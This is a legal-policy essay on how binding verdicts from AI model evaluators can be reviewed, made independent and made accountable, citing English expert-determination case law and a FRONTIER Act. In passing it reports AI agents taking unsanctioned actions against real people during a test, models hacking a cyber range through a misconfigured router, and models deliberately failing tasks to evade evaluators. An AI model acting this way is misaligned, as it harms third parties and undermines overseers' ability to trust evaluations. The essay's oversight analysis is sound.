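Some errors are easy to find, but their effect is unknown. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a practice network for testing attacks, and this one simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in an earlier range, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range had none.

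Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

But AISI had set up the network incorrectly. It intended the models to break into the outer machines before they could reach anything important. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside. They could therefore skip that step and reach protected services, including the servers that control users' accounts.

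AISI disclosed the fault and said the models had in effect started from assumed compromise, as if they already had a foothold in the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that AISI still thought the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability. One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The router matters most to the "end-to-end" part of that criterion, because the models could skip part of the attack. But they still had no login details and had to work out the remaining steps themselves.

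AISI's findings didn't bind OpenAI. But if a contract had barred the release of any model that could take over the network from outside, OpenAI would have had a decent case for manifest error. Nobody disputes that the router was wrong. Under the *Veba* definition, OpenAI would need to show only that the fault was obviously capable of affecting the result, and a way around the outer defences seems to meet that test. A customer could reply that a model able to beat the inner defences would probably have beaten the outer ones too.

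Neither side could prove its point from the score, so a reviewer who upheld or cancelled the verdict on that basis would be guessing. It would be better to ask first whether the fault made the attack easier or harder. The router made it easier, which casts doubt on the two models' successes but not on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. If Sol couldn't take over the network with a head start, it would be unlikely to have done better without one, though AISI notes that more time or different prompting might have helped it. If a fault made the attack harder, a reviewer should instead be suspicious of any model that passed because its attack failed.

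The reviewer should next check the network records for each run. Runs in which the model never used the false traffic are still good evidence of an attack from outside. If there are too few of those, the evaluator can fix the router and repeat the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so another 12 would cost roughly $2,000 in model usage. AISI tested that model in four days. A repeat is so much quicker than the 26-month West Ham case that there is little reason to litigate the likely effect of the fault.

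AISI has chosen a similar remedy for the next version of Zero Energy, which will test models separately from outside the network and from an existing foothold. A binding verdict could be split in the same way, with the finding about a model that starts inside standing while the evaluator repeats the test from outside. The developer should hold the model back until the new result arrives, for the reasons that favour obeying an adverse verdict during any short review.

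A reviewer should treat deliberate simplifications differently from mistakes. According to Zorz, AISI also turned off Windows security features, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. If the instructions the parties agreed to allow this, the evaluator has made no error. The report should still disclose the change, since real companies may have these protections switched on.

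### Four standards of review

A contract could bar all review for error, allow it only for manifest error, let a reviewer reject unreasonable conclusions, or give the losing side a full rehearing. Under a reasonableness standard, the reviewer can study the evidence in depth but must accept any conclusion that a competent evaluator could have reached. A court would apply a similar test to a final emergency order under the FRONTIER Act.

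A safeguard test can illustrate the difference between manifest error and reasonableness. An evaluator might ask a model for weapons advice only in English, get nothing but refusals, and conclude that the safeguards are adequate. This verdict contains no manifest error, since every refusal is genuine. But a specialist who spent a week on the evidence might show that it was unreasonable, because people can ask in other languages and no competent evaluator would have tested only in English.

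The times in this table are rough estimates for the 50-task test and assume that a technical specialist does the review. A court would take far longer.

| Standard | Question for the reviewer | Cost and delay | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review for error | None | None | None |
| Manifest error | Is there a mistake that nobody could defend? | A few days, if the logs are well organised | Miscounts and absurd readings of the contract |
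| Reasonableness | Could a competent evaluator have reached this conclusion? | One or two weeks | The same, plus conclusions that the evidence can't support |
| Full rehearing | What is the right answer? | Several weeks, often with new test runs | Potentially any error, though the reviewer may add new ones |

When a model has failed, the sales lost during a review will probably cost the developer far more than the specialist's fee. When a model has passed and is already on sale, a slow review prolongs the public's exposure to any danger that the evaluator missed.

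A full rehearing may not be the most accurate form of review. Suppose 20 of 100 disputed verdicts are wrong. Six contain obvious blunders, four more are unreasonable, and the other ten are close calls that went the wrong way. Reviewers who applied their standard perfectly would leave 14 wrong verdicts if they overturned only manifest errors, and 10 if they overturned every unreasonable verdict.

In a full rehearing, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would correct 18 of the 20 wrong verdicts but also overturn 8 of the 80 correct ones. That leaves 10 wrong verdicts, no better than the reasonableness review and at much greater expense. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would leave only 5, but one who is right 80% of the time, as the evaluators were, would leave 20, as many as before the rehearing.

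These numbers are invented, but the problem is real because few people are clearly better at AI evaluation than the evaluators whose work they would review. A full rehearing therefore makes most sense when the reviewer will have something the evaluator lacked, such as more test runs, access to the developer's private records, or a repaired router. It adds much less when the reviewer only rereads the same transcripts and forms a different opinion.

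For a count of completed tasks, review for manifest or mathematical error is probably enough, because the parties can settle most close calls in the scoring rules. That standard works poorly for judgements about safeguards, which rarely contain an obvious error. An evaluator could do weak work for years without having a verdict overturned, so reasonableness is a better standard for these judgements.

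A pass should also be easier to overturn than a fail, since a mistaken pass can harm people who never signed the contract. The contract could let a reviewer suspend a pass for being unreasonable but overturn a fail only for manifest or mathematical error. Developers would object because this makes a pass less valuable to them, but a developer that has done well on a fair test is unlikely to lose its pass in a reasonableness review.

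The parties can also limit how long the review takes. Phillips's definition, which applies unless the contract provides otherwise, requires an investigation "limited in time and extent". An AI contract might give a reviewer three working days, the logs and one page of comments from each side. If the reviewer still isn't sure there is a manifest error, the verdict stands.

### What the evaluator must write down

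An expert who gives no reasons is harder to challenge, as *Jones* showed. Mowschenson gave reasons, in what Hill Dickinson's *Court finds expert determination not binding due to manifest errors* (2025) calls a "reasoned" determination. The High Court found two errors in it, and overturning those findings took another year. An evaluator that wants its verdicts to last therefore has a motive to write as little as possible, so the contract should require reasons.

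The evaluator must keep some records even if nobody can review its verdict for error, because a party can still allege fraud or a departure from instructions. It should record the exact model version, the settings, and how its actions compared with each instruction.

To check for manifest error, a reviewer also needs the score for each task, the rule behind it, and the transcript passage that supports it. The transcripts alone would be of little use, because nobody can easily demonstrate an error in such long records without an index. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Reading that many at an ordinary speed would take a person about two years of full-time work. Much of the total may be the model rereading its own earlier output, but even a twentieth of it would take more than a month to read.

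A reviewer applying a reasonableness standard also needs to know the evaluator's reasoning. For each doubtful transcript, the evaluator should explain in a few sentences why it chose one score over the other. It should also list the tests it considered but didn't run. In the safeguard example, a note that the evaluator skipped other languages for lack of time would give the reviewer almost all the information needed to judge whether the omission was reasonable. The evaluator should write these notes before it adds up the score, because once it knows the result, it may write them to defend that result.

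For a full rehearing, the evaluator has to preserve the test, including the agent program and a working copy of the practice network, and the developer has to preserve the model. If the developer deleted or retrained a failed version, nobody could repeat the test, so under the contract, an adverse verdict should stand whenever the developer can't produce the version the evaluator tested. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a perfect copy won't repeat the first run exactly, and the original transcripts remain the only evidence of what happened in it.

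Full transcripts can also reveal behaviour that a pass-or-fail score was never meant to measure and would not show. AISI investigated 122 runs of the challenge in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts, and found that in 10 of them an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

Transcripts of successful attacks may explain how to break into real systems, and they may contain the developer's trade secrets. The evaluator should therefore give them only to the reviewer, under a duty of confidence, and keep them for as long as anyone can challenge the verdict. To prove later that nobody has edited them, the evaluator can lodge a digital fingerprint of the files with a third party on the day it signs the verdict. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, and it reveals nothing about the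 attacks.

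## Who appoints and pays the evaluator, and when bias undoes a verdict

Transcripts can show how an evaluator scored each task, but not whether it hoped for another contract. Suppose the developer chose the evaluator that scored the two disputed partial break-ins as failures and passed the model with 9. The developer also pays it $2 million a year and will decide next month whether to renew its contract. Neither score is a manifest error, so a customer who suspects favouritism has to challenge the evaluator's impartiality instead of the score.

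### Actual bias and apparent bias

An English court will set aside an expert's decision for fraud, collusion or actual bias. An evaluator commits fraud if it signs a score it knows is false. It colludes if it secretly gives the developer the tasks in advance to train the model on. Lord Denning said in *Campbell* that "fraud or collusion unravels everything", so the developer probably couldn't save the verdict by showing that the model would have passed anyway.

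An expert's decision is actually biased if partiality or prejudice influenced it, even without a conspiracy. But the customer has to prove that influence. Without an incriminating email, the only evidence is two debatable scores and the date of the renewal, which make the evaluator look biased but don't prove that it was.

A judge can't hear a case if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, however honest the judge is. According to a summary of *AMEC Capital Projects Ltd v Whitefriars City Estates Ltd* (2004), natural justice, which requires a fair hearing before an unbiased tribunal, binds arbitrators just as it binds judges. Construction adjudicators can also be accused of apparent bias, and in *Fileturn Ltd v Royal Garden Hotel Ltd* the judge considered whether there was a plain case of it.

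Experts get more leeway, because a challenger must prove actual bias. Lawyers trace this rule to *Macro v Thompson*, the litigation in which a valuer used the wrong company's assets. *Expert or arbitrator?* (Quan-Sing, Bavcevic and Baxter, 2026) cites one of the judgments in that litigation for the rule.

In the less clear-cut case of *Owen Pell v Bindi* (2008), a builder and its client, Bindi, had appointed an expert to settle the final bill. He decided that Bindi owed about £53,000, but Bindi refused to pay and accused him of both actual and apparent bias. Brewer Consulting's *Grounds For Setting Aside An Expert Determination* (2008) reports that he had met each side separately and disregarded a letter that arrived after his deadline. The judge found no evidence of actual bias, and the claim of apparent bias failed the fair-minded observer test. The complaint about the meetings was especially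 weak because Bindi could have objected at the time.

Since Bindi lost on both tests, the case doesn't settle whether the appearance of bias would have been enough. CMS's *Owen Pell Limited v Bindi (London) Limited* lists only actual bias among the grounds for refusing to enforce a decision, which is consistent with *Macro*. A customer whose only evidence of bias was suspicious timing would therefore probably lose.

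### Contracts that require independence

The customer's chances improve if the contract calls for an "independent" evaluator. The Court of Appeal's *John Brian Hopkinson v Jane Hickton and Others* (2016) concerned a minority shareholder, Hopkinson, who had agreed to sell his shares at a price based on an independent valuation of land in Derbyshire. The valuer put the land at £5.9 million, which made the shares worthless. His report disclosed that he had earlier signed off a valuation of a property portfolio that included the same land.

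According to CMS's *Previous valuation of same property by the same valuer does not preclude independence*, the court held that Hopkinson didn't have to prove actual bias. It asked whether, on the day of the appointment, the valuer had a connection with a party or the property, or an interest in the outcome, and if so, whether that created a real risk, viewed objectively, that he would be partial. Hopkinson still lost, mainly because the valuer hadn't realised at the time that he had dealt with this land before. His firm's computerised conflict check had missed it.

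Under that reasoning, an AI evaluator could benefit from keeping poor records of its staff's past work. A contract can avoid this by listing the ties that disqualify an evaluator and stating that they do so even if the evaluator didn't know about them.

It should also specify who may complain. In *Ballymaloe Pty Ltd v Retail Shop Leases Tribunal* (Supreme Court of Queensland, 2003), a landlord and a newsagent chose a valuer to set a new rent, although both knew his firm was also the landlord's letting agent. He cut the rent from A$90,312 a year to A$55,000 before tax. The landlord then argued that the valuer wasn't independent of the landlord. A tribunal held that both sides had waived that objection by appointing him, but the judge ruled that they couldn't waive it because a statute required independence.

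An AI developer whose model fails an evaluation could likewise argue that its own payments had compromised the evaluator. A contract can prevent this by letting a party challenge a verdict only over ties it didn't create. If a statute requires independence, though, such a clause might not work, and the legislature would have to deal with the problem.

### How fair an expert has to be

English judges also expect experts to act fairly, but what this requires depends on the circumstances. Saidov explains that an expert may act unfairly by communicating with only one side or letting only one side make its case. Even then, a court may uphold the expert's decision.

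*Amec v Secretary of State for Transport* shows how far this flexibility can go. Amec had built a motorway viaduct that developed defects. Twelve days before the legal deadline for bringing a claim, the Highways Agency asked the contract's engineer to decide whether Amec was responsible. A week later, the engineer ruled against Amec without asking for its side. The solicitor Ashley Pigott adds that the engineer had started drafting the decision before the formal request arrived, and that the client had warned the engineer that it might face claims too. Blaming Amec could therefore have been in the engineer's own interest.

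The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2005. According to Fenwick Elliott's summary, the engineer had to be independent and honest but didn't have to follow the rules of natural justice. Lord Justice May thought fairness could require an engineer to decide quickly when a deadline was close. Lord Justice Rix dissented because he didn't think the engineer could decide without any reference to Amec.

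The majority's view is easier to accept because the engineer's decision was only a step towards arbitration, where Amec could still argue its case. That view would be much harder to defend if the decision had been final.

*Bernhard Schulte v Nile Holdings* involved a binding determination about the sale of some ships. The expert relied partly on material that the sellers hadn't seen. Saidov reports that the court found no unfairness, partly because the expert's remit allowed this and it didn't conflict with the contract's procedure. In another case he describes, an expert failed to send documents to one party, but the court treated this as a minor lapse that didn't affect the decision.

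Australian courts may require even less. In *Jako v Perkins* (2026), the Supreme Court of Western Australia held that the expert only had to follow the process in the contract and its rules. Quan-Sing and colleagues warn that the losing company has appealed.

Under these cases, an AI evaluator could discuss the doubtful transcripts with the developer for a week, hear nothing from the customer, and still produce a valid verdict if the contract allowed that. Parties who want equal treatment should ask for it. In *Vitaly Orlov v Magnus Leonard Roth And Another* (2020), where two shareholders needed a valuation, the Hong Kong Court of First Instance required every communication with the valuer to be open to both of them.

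### Why the looser rule suits commercial parties

There are good reasons not to treat an expert like a judge. Experts use their own knowledge and often investigate for themselves, and they may meet each side separately. Those with the most experience in a small trade have usually worked for many of the companies in it. Private companies often have their shares valued by their own auditor, as in *Dean v Prince*, who may have taken fees from the company for years. If the appearance of bias were enough to undo a valuation, many of these would fail, and the losing side would always have something to investigate.

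The parties can also protect themselves against bias. In Hopkinson's case, the other side named three valuers, he picked one, and the two sides agreed to share the cost equally at first. Each side had money at stake and a reason to look for favouritism towards the other.

That protection largely disappears when the developer chooses the evaluator, pays it and controls its access to the model. The developer has no reason to complain if the evaluator is too lenient. A customer that joins the contract can complain, but it may not know about the evaluator's other work. The actual-bias rule relies on a well-informed opponent, and an AI evaluation may not have one.

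### Fees, jobs, shares and access

An evaluator can depend on a developer without any improper agreement. Suppose the evaluator with the $2 million contract thinks it has a 90% chance of renewal if the model passes, but only 60% if the model fails. Failing the model would therefore reduce the evaluator's expected revenue the following year by $600,000. This can affect how the evaluator scores a partial break-in even if nobody mentions it.

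Individual testers may have their own conflicts of interest. They may have recently worked for the developer or hope to work there soon, and former employees may still own shares. If a tester holds $500,000 of the developer's shares and a failed test would cut their value by 5%, honestly reporting a failure would cost the tester $25,000.

An evaluator funded by donations can refuse a developer's fees, but it still depends on the developer for access to the model and, for some questions, to internal records and staff. The developer can respond to a harsh report by giving the evaluator less time or fewer records for the next model, so an evaluator with more useful access has more to lose.

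Such ties don't always lead to a favourable verdict, as METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows. This is encouraging, but criticisms that evaluators decided not to make are much harder to discover.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

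The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

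Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has legitimate secrets, and an employee can be right to talk to an evaluator but wrong to share a particular document. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators. METR could then miss a problem without knowing that anyone had withheld information.

A contract for a binding verdict should therefore name the employees who may speak to the evaluator and state what they may share. It should also protect them from punishment for good-faith disclosures to the evaluator. If the developer removes one of them during the evaluation, the evaluator should be able to interview that person and mention the removal in its report.

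### Rules on money and movement

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. The standard has little legal effect by itself, but the parties can write it into the evaluator's instructions. A serious breach could then be a material departure from those instructions that invalidates the verdict, and the customer wouldn't have to prove bias.

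*Frontier AI Auditing* and the FRONTIER Act address many of the same ties. The Act has separate rules for IVOs and for the auditors who would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. The largest developers would need both an IVO and an auditor.

| Tie | Brundage and colleagues | FRONTIER Act: compliance auditors | FRONTIER Act: IVOs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
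| Fees | Disclose financial relationships and urgently explore other ways of paying | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | Report funding sources and revenue; no express ban on result-based pay |
| Ownership | Disclose financial relationships | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Show independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and keep it |
| Staff movement | Cooling-off periods in both directions | Report any conflicts among the audit staff | Audit their own personnel and leadership for independence |
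| Choice of evaluator | Standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor | The developer chooses | The developer chooses among licensed IVOs |

The ban on result-based pay stops a developer from offering a bonus for a pass. It doesn't remove the $600,000 incentive, because the developer can pay the same fee whatever the result and still hire someone else next year after a failing result. The ban on financial interests applies to the developer and the auditor, so it may not cover shares that an individual tester owns. The auditor would have to list its staff's conflicts in its report, but disclosing them doesn't remove them.

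The licensing test for IVOs is potentially much stricter, but the U.S. House text doesn't define "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". An IVO's main customers would be AI developers, so if earning most of its income from them counted as dependence, hardly any IVO could get a licence. If it didn't count, the test would exclude the most obvious tie to the industry. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to settle this in regulations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were in practice.

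Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods. A tester who can't join the developer for a year after the evaluation has less incentive to please it, and disclosure can't address that incentive. But good specialists may refuse evaluation work if it closes off other jobs.

### Choosing between honest evaluators

A developer can get a lenient verdict from an unbiased evaluator. Suppose a model fully completes 8 of the 50 tasks and partly breaks in on 4 others, and the contract lets the evaluator decide whether partial break-ins count as successes. Five qualified evaluators would honestly count none, one, two, three and four of them, giving scores of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The two with the lowest scores would pass the model and the other three would fail it.

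If everyone knows the evaluators' habits from past reports, the result depends on how the parties choose:

| Method | Evaluator's score | Chance that the model passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer chooses | 8 | 100% |
| The customer chooses | 12 | 0% |
| Each side names two, and a court picks one at random | 8, 9, 11 or 12 | 50% |
| Draw lots among all five | Any from 8 to 12 | 40% |
| Each side strikes out one, then draw lots | 9, 10 or 11 | 33% |
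| The developer names three, and the customer picks one | 10 | 0% |

No court would find actual bias here, since every evaluator applies the same standard to every client. The last method, which Hopkinson's settlement used, works surprisingly well. The developer names the three most lenient evaluators, the customer picks the strictest of those, and they end up with the one in the middle. But this requires a customer whose interests differ from the developer's and who knows enough to choose well. No such customer takes part when a developer hires an IVO under the FRONTIER Act.

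A public body could take the customer's place, choosing evaluators with the right skills and reassigning any that became too close to a developer. But officials have interests too. A government could pick the strictest evaluator to punish a company or the most lenient to help it. After the suspension of Fable 5, developers would have reason to worry about being punished this way.

Choosing evaluators by lot makes both kinds of favouritism harder, and a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it may help. Factories there usually chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund, and their readings were checked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories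 polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may explain only part of the improvement. The result may also not fully apply to AI, because measuring smoke from a chimney is easier than judging a developer's safeguards.

A combination would probably work best for AI. A public body would keep a list of evaluators qualified for each kind of test and choose one by public draw for a fixed term of perhaps three years. The developer would pay the usual cost into a fund, which would pay the evaluator regardless of the verdict. If the same evaluator couldn't serve the next term, it would have no renewal to protect. The developer could object to an evaluator for a real conflict of interest, such as also advising the developer's main competitor, but not for a reputation for strictness.

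The FRONTIER Act doesn't go this far, but the Under Secretary could order extra assessments under it to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The wording arguably allows such an order to go directly to a licensed IVO that the developer didn't choose. If the Under Secretary ordered repeats of a tenth of all assessments, with the second IVO drawn by lot, lenient IVOs would know that someone might check their work and that they could lose their licences.

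### Too few evaluators

The main objection to strict independence rules is that they could exclude most of the people who are able to evaluate AI models. Developers employ many of the specialists who understand the models best, and capable outside organisations are already scarce. The rules could therefore leave evaluations to people who are independent but can't recognise a successful attack.

The effect depends on how the rule defines a conflict. Suppose 60 people can lead a difficult safeguard test, and 40 of them recently worked for one of four large developers, 10 for each. A rule that excludes anyone who recently worked for any developer leaves 20. If the rule only stops people from testing their former employer, 50 remain for each developer. Under this narrower rule, though, a former employee of one developer may still own its shares and could profit when a rival's model fails. Requiring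 testers to sell their shares in all AI developers would remove that conflict without excluding anyone willing to sell.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that evaluators that lack expertise could subcontract or form consortia. A specialist with a conflict of interest could then help design the tasks or explain an unusual attack while someone else decided the score. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO's subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO, so this arrangement might work better under a private contract.

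The objection is stronger under the bill because the largest developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. If the independence test were so strict that nobody passed, they would never have to hire one. If only one organisation passed, every developer would have to use it, a lottery would be pointless, and any blind spot in its methods would affect every model.

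While evaluators are scarce, it would be better to vary how binding their verdicts are than to exclude everyone with a past connection to the developer. An evaluator with a disclosed tie could still run the 50 tasks, and a fail could take effect at once, since the tie gives the evaluator no obvious reason to be too harsh. A pass should become final only after an evaluator without that tie has rescored the doubtful transcripts. Rescoring the two partial break-ins might take an afternoon.

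## Who bears the loss when the evaluator is wrong?

A second scorer will catch some mistakes, but others will become apparent only after people have acted on the verdict. By then a customer may have installed a model that should have failed, or a developer may have lost weeks of sales over a model that should have passed. If the verdict is final, the injured party can only try to recover the loss from the evaluator.

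### The nephew's shares

Ivor Arenson worked for a private company that his uncle Archy controlled, and owned a few shares he had been given. He had agreed that if he left, his uncle would buy them at a "fair value" that the company's auditors would set as experts. He left in April 1970. The auditors valued the shares at about £4,917, and he sold at that price. The following January, the same firm co-signed a report for the company's flotation that implied the shares were worth at least £29,500.

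In *Arenson v Casson Beckman Rutley & Co*, Arenson sued the auditors who had valued his shares, alleging negligence. The lower courts held that he had no claim. For about a century, judges had treated a valuer whose figure bound two parties as a kind of arbitrator, and arbitrators were immune. The House of Lords (1975) unanimously let the claim go ahead, but didn't decide whether the auditors had been careless. A higher share price later would not have proved that they had, because a small holding in a private company is normally worth less per share than the whole company, and the business might also have improved after the valuation.

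Lord Simon started from the rule that people who cause damage by breaching a duty of care should compensate for it, so anyone claiming immunity has to justify an exception. He also pointed out that immunity would leave the victim of a negligent valuation worse off than the loser of an arbitration, who could ask a court to rule on a point of law.

An expert who acts like a judge could still be immune from being sued, but Lord Simon and Lord Wheatley thought this required a definite dispute before the expert started work. Jones (2023), in *Expert Determination in Commercial Contracts*, describes newer clauses that send whole disputes to an expert, who might therefore be harder to sue. An evaluator that tests a model before release usually starts work before any dispute exists, so an English court would probably let the parties sue it. A specialist who later hears both sides argue over two partial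 break-ins would have a better claim to immunity.

### Whether finality depends on liability

In *Campbell v Edwards*, as printed by Estates Gazette, Lord Denning recalled that when nobody could sue a valuer, courts "used to look for some way of upsetting" a valuation that was badly wrong. He said they no longer needed to, because the injured party could now claim damages from the valuer.

Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane pointed out that the landlord could not both escape the £10,000 price and recover damages from the valuers. If their negligence had released him from the price, he would have suffered no loss to sue for.

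Saidov thinks the new liability was one reason courts had to narrow the grounds of challenge, but notes that another legal writer, Berg, questioned the link in 1993. Berg's doubt is reasonable, because Denning's main argument was that the parties had agreed to be bound, which is just as true when the valuer can't pay damages. Denning also said that valuers could exempt themselves from liability with a special clause, and he didn't suggest that this would make their valuations easier to overturn.

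A verdict can probably be final even if nobody can sue the evaluator, but its finality is then much harder to defend. A developer whose model failed because of three miscounted tasks would have to accept the result and bear the whole loss.

### What a claimant has to prove

A party suing a valuer must show that the valuer owed it a duty, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional, and thereby caused it a loss. Valuation is inexact, so courts allow a margin of error. In *Singer & Friedlander Ltd v John D Wood & Co*, as summarised by isurv, the judge called this margin a "bracket" and expected a competent valuer's figure to fall within it. In *Corisand Investments Ltd v Druce & Co* (1978), which concerned a hotel, the parties agreed on a margin of 15%, according to isurv. If a hotel were worth £1 million, any valuation from £850,000 to £1.15 million would be within that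 margin.

An expert who uses a faulty method may not be liable if a competent expert could have reached the same answer. In *Curry's Group Plc v Martin* (1999), the claimant argued that it could recover damages for a surveyor's faulty method even if a competent surveyor could have set the same rent. The judge followed an earlier decision that went against that argument.

The standard also depends on whom the parties chose. In *Whiteoak v Walker* (1988), the judge held that shareholders who had asked their company's auditor to value shares expected an auditor's skills, not those of a specialist share valuer. A customer that hires a general software tester to judge biological risks might therefore have trouble complaining that a biologist would have done better.

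These rules would leave some bad AI verdicts without a remedy. Suppose competent evaluators could reasonably score a model anywhere from 9 to 11, depending on how they treat two partial break-ins. The evaluator marks both as successes, then adds up wrongly and reports 9. It was careless, but on the reasoning in *Curry's* the customer might recover nothing, because a careful evaluator could also have reported 9. The customer would do better to seek a correction for manifest error. If the model deliberately failed some tasks and no competent evaluator would have noticed, the customer has neither remedy.

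### Share prices and catastrophes

Damages for a mistaken share price are fairly easy to calculate. If Arenson's shares really were worth £29,500, he lost about £24,600. His uncle gained the same amount, and the error couldn't cost either of them much more than the shares were worth.

The loss from a missed catastrophe has no such limit. If an evaluator wrongly passed a model that then caused the $20 billion incident discussed earlier, the loss would be 10,000 times the $2 million annual fee in the last section. The victims would also have to prove that a correct verdict would have prevented the attack. The developer might have released the model anyway, or the attackers might have used a different one.

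Many victims would struggle even to show that the evaluator owed them a duty. Estates Gazette's *Smith v Eric S Bush* reports that the House of Lords let a home buyer sue a valuer hired by the mortgage lender, because the valuer knew the buyer would rely on the report. A customer that installed a model because of an evaluator's report could make a similar argument. A hospital attacked by someone using the model probably couldn't, since it had never seen the report.

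A developer that loses sales because of a false alarm has a much simpler case. It knows who made the mistake, probably has a contract with them, and can use its accounts to show what it was earning before the suspension. Without special rules, then, an evaluator may have more to fear from a false alarm than from a missed catastrophe, even though the missed catastrophe does far more harm.

### The FRONTIER Act's immunity clause

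The FRONTIER Act would widen that gap. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *A View from DC* that an earlier draft already contained a liability shield for IVOs. The U.S. House text would make an IVO immune from "all claims for loss" connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed, provided it had a licence at the time. An IVO that later lost its licence would keep the immunity for its earlier work.

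The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of emergency drugs and vaccines. Under that definition, even gross carelessness isn't enough, because the IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a very serious risk.

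Claimants would also have to prove the misconduct, and that it caused the injury, by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had a chance to move for dismissal and the judge ruled on any such motion. That is a serious obstacle, because those documents would probably contain the best evidence that an IVO knowingly hid a danger. An IVO that had complied with the bill and with the government's rules and recommendations would win automatically.

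The exception doesn't cover property. Suppose an IVO takes a bribe to conceal a weakness, and an attack then destroys $2 billion of property without hurting anyone. The owners couldn't recover anything from the IVO, even if they could prove the bribe. They could still try to sue the developer, since the clause protects only IVOs.

Smaller disasters might expose an IVO to more legal risk than larger ones. If an attack caused $900 million of damage, less than the bill's $1 billion threshold, its victims could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized and that they could bring an ordinary negligence claim. A careless IVO might then have to defend that claim but be immune from one for $1.1 billion.

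### Suing over a false alarm

Suppose an IVO wrongly reports an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary of Commerce suspends the model for 45 days before finding that the danger wasn't real. Based on the earlier figures, the developer could lose about $205 million.

The immunity clause probably wouldn't protect the IVO, because no catastrophic risk had materialized. The IVO could argue that the clause also covers losses "relating to" materialization, and that a warning relates to a disaster that might happen. But the bill's definition of a critical safety incident refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which suggests that a risk materializes only when the disaster happens.

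Nothing else in the bill clearly blocks the claim. The bill preserves state laws that apply to everyone, such as those on negligence and breach of contract. The developer might also sue for defamation if the IVO's published report drove customers away.

The developer could still lose the lawsuit. The IVO could reply that the Secretary decided to suspend, and that the bill required the IVO to report its findings. Its contract with the developer might also waive such claims, but developers choose among IVOs and could avoid any that insisted on a waiver. But even a weak lawsuit could ruin a small IVO.

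As drafted, the bill would protect an IVO that carelessly missed a catastrophe, but might not protect one that carelessly gave a false warning of catastrophe.

### The threat of losing a licence

The bill's licensing rules encourage IVOs to be cautious. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified proves inadequately protected, even if nobody is harmed. It has a defence if it reported the weakness and the developer ignored its advice, but not if its own work was also to blame.

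This is stricter than negligence. An IVO that used the best available methods but missed a model's sandbagging would lose its licence for a mistake that any competent evaluator would have made. None of the listed grounds for revocation deals specifically with false alarms.

The threat of revocation therefore encourages an IVO to report its suspicions, but the threat of a lawsuit discourages it. Suppose an IVO sees signs of a serious weakness but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the weakness is real. If it stayed silent about a real weakness, it would certainly lose its licence, which is worth $5 million to it, so silence has an expected cost of $500,000. If it reports a weakness that isn't real, there is a 2% chance that it will have to pay the developer $50 million, so a warning has an expected cost of $900,000. The IVO would save $400,000 by saying nothing. If it were immune from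 liability for honest warnings, reporting would cost it less than staying silent.

Competition between IVOs may also discourage caution. King points out that developers will avoid an IVO known for being slow or expensive. A careful IVO may well be both. Revocation also depends on the government noticing that a verified model is inadequate. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill does to set up the office responsible for noticing. If there were only two or three IVOs, officials might also hesitate to close one.

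### Whether evaluators need immunity

An evaluator could hardly operate if it might owe billions of dollars. Suppose a court held it liable for $1 billion, 5% of the loss from the $20 billion incident. If the chance of the incident was 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected cost would be $1 million a year, half its fee. An insurer would charge more than that to cover such a large and unfamiliar risk, if it offered cover at all. An evaluator that couldn't buy insurance might leave the business, or fail every model it had the slightest doubt about.

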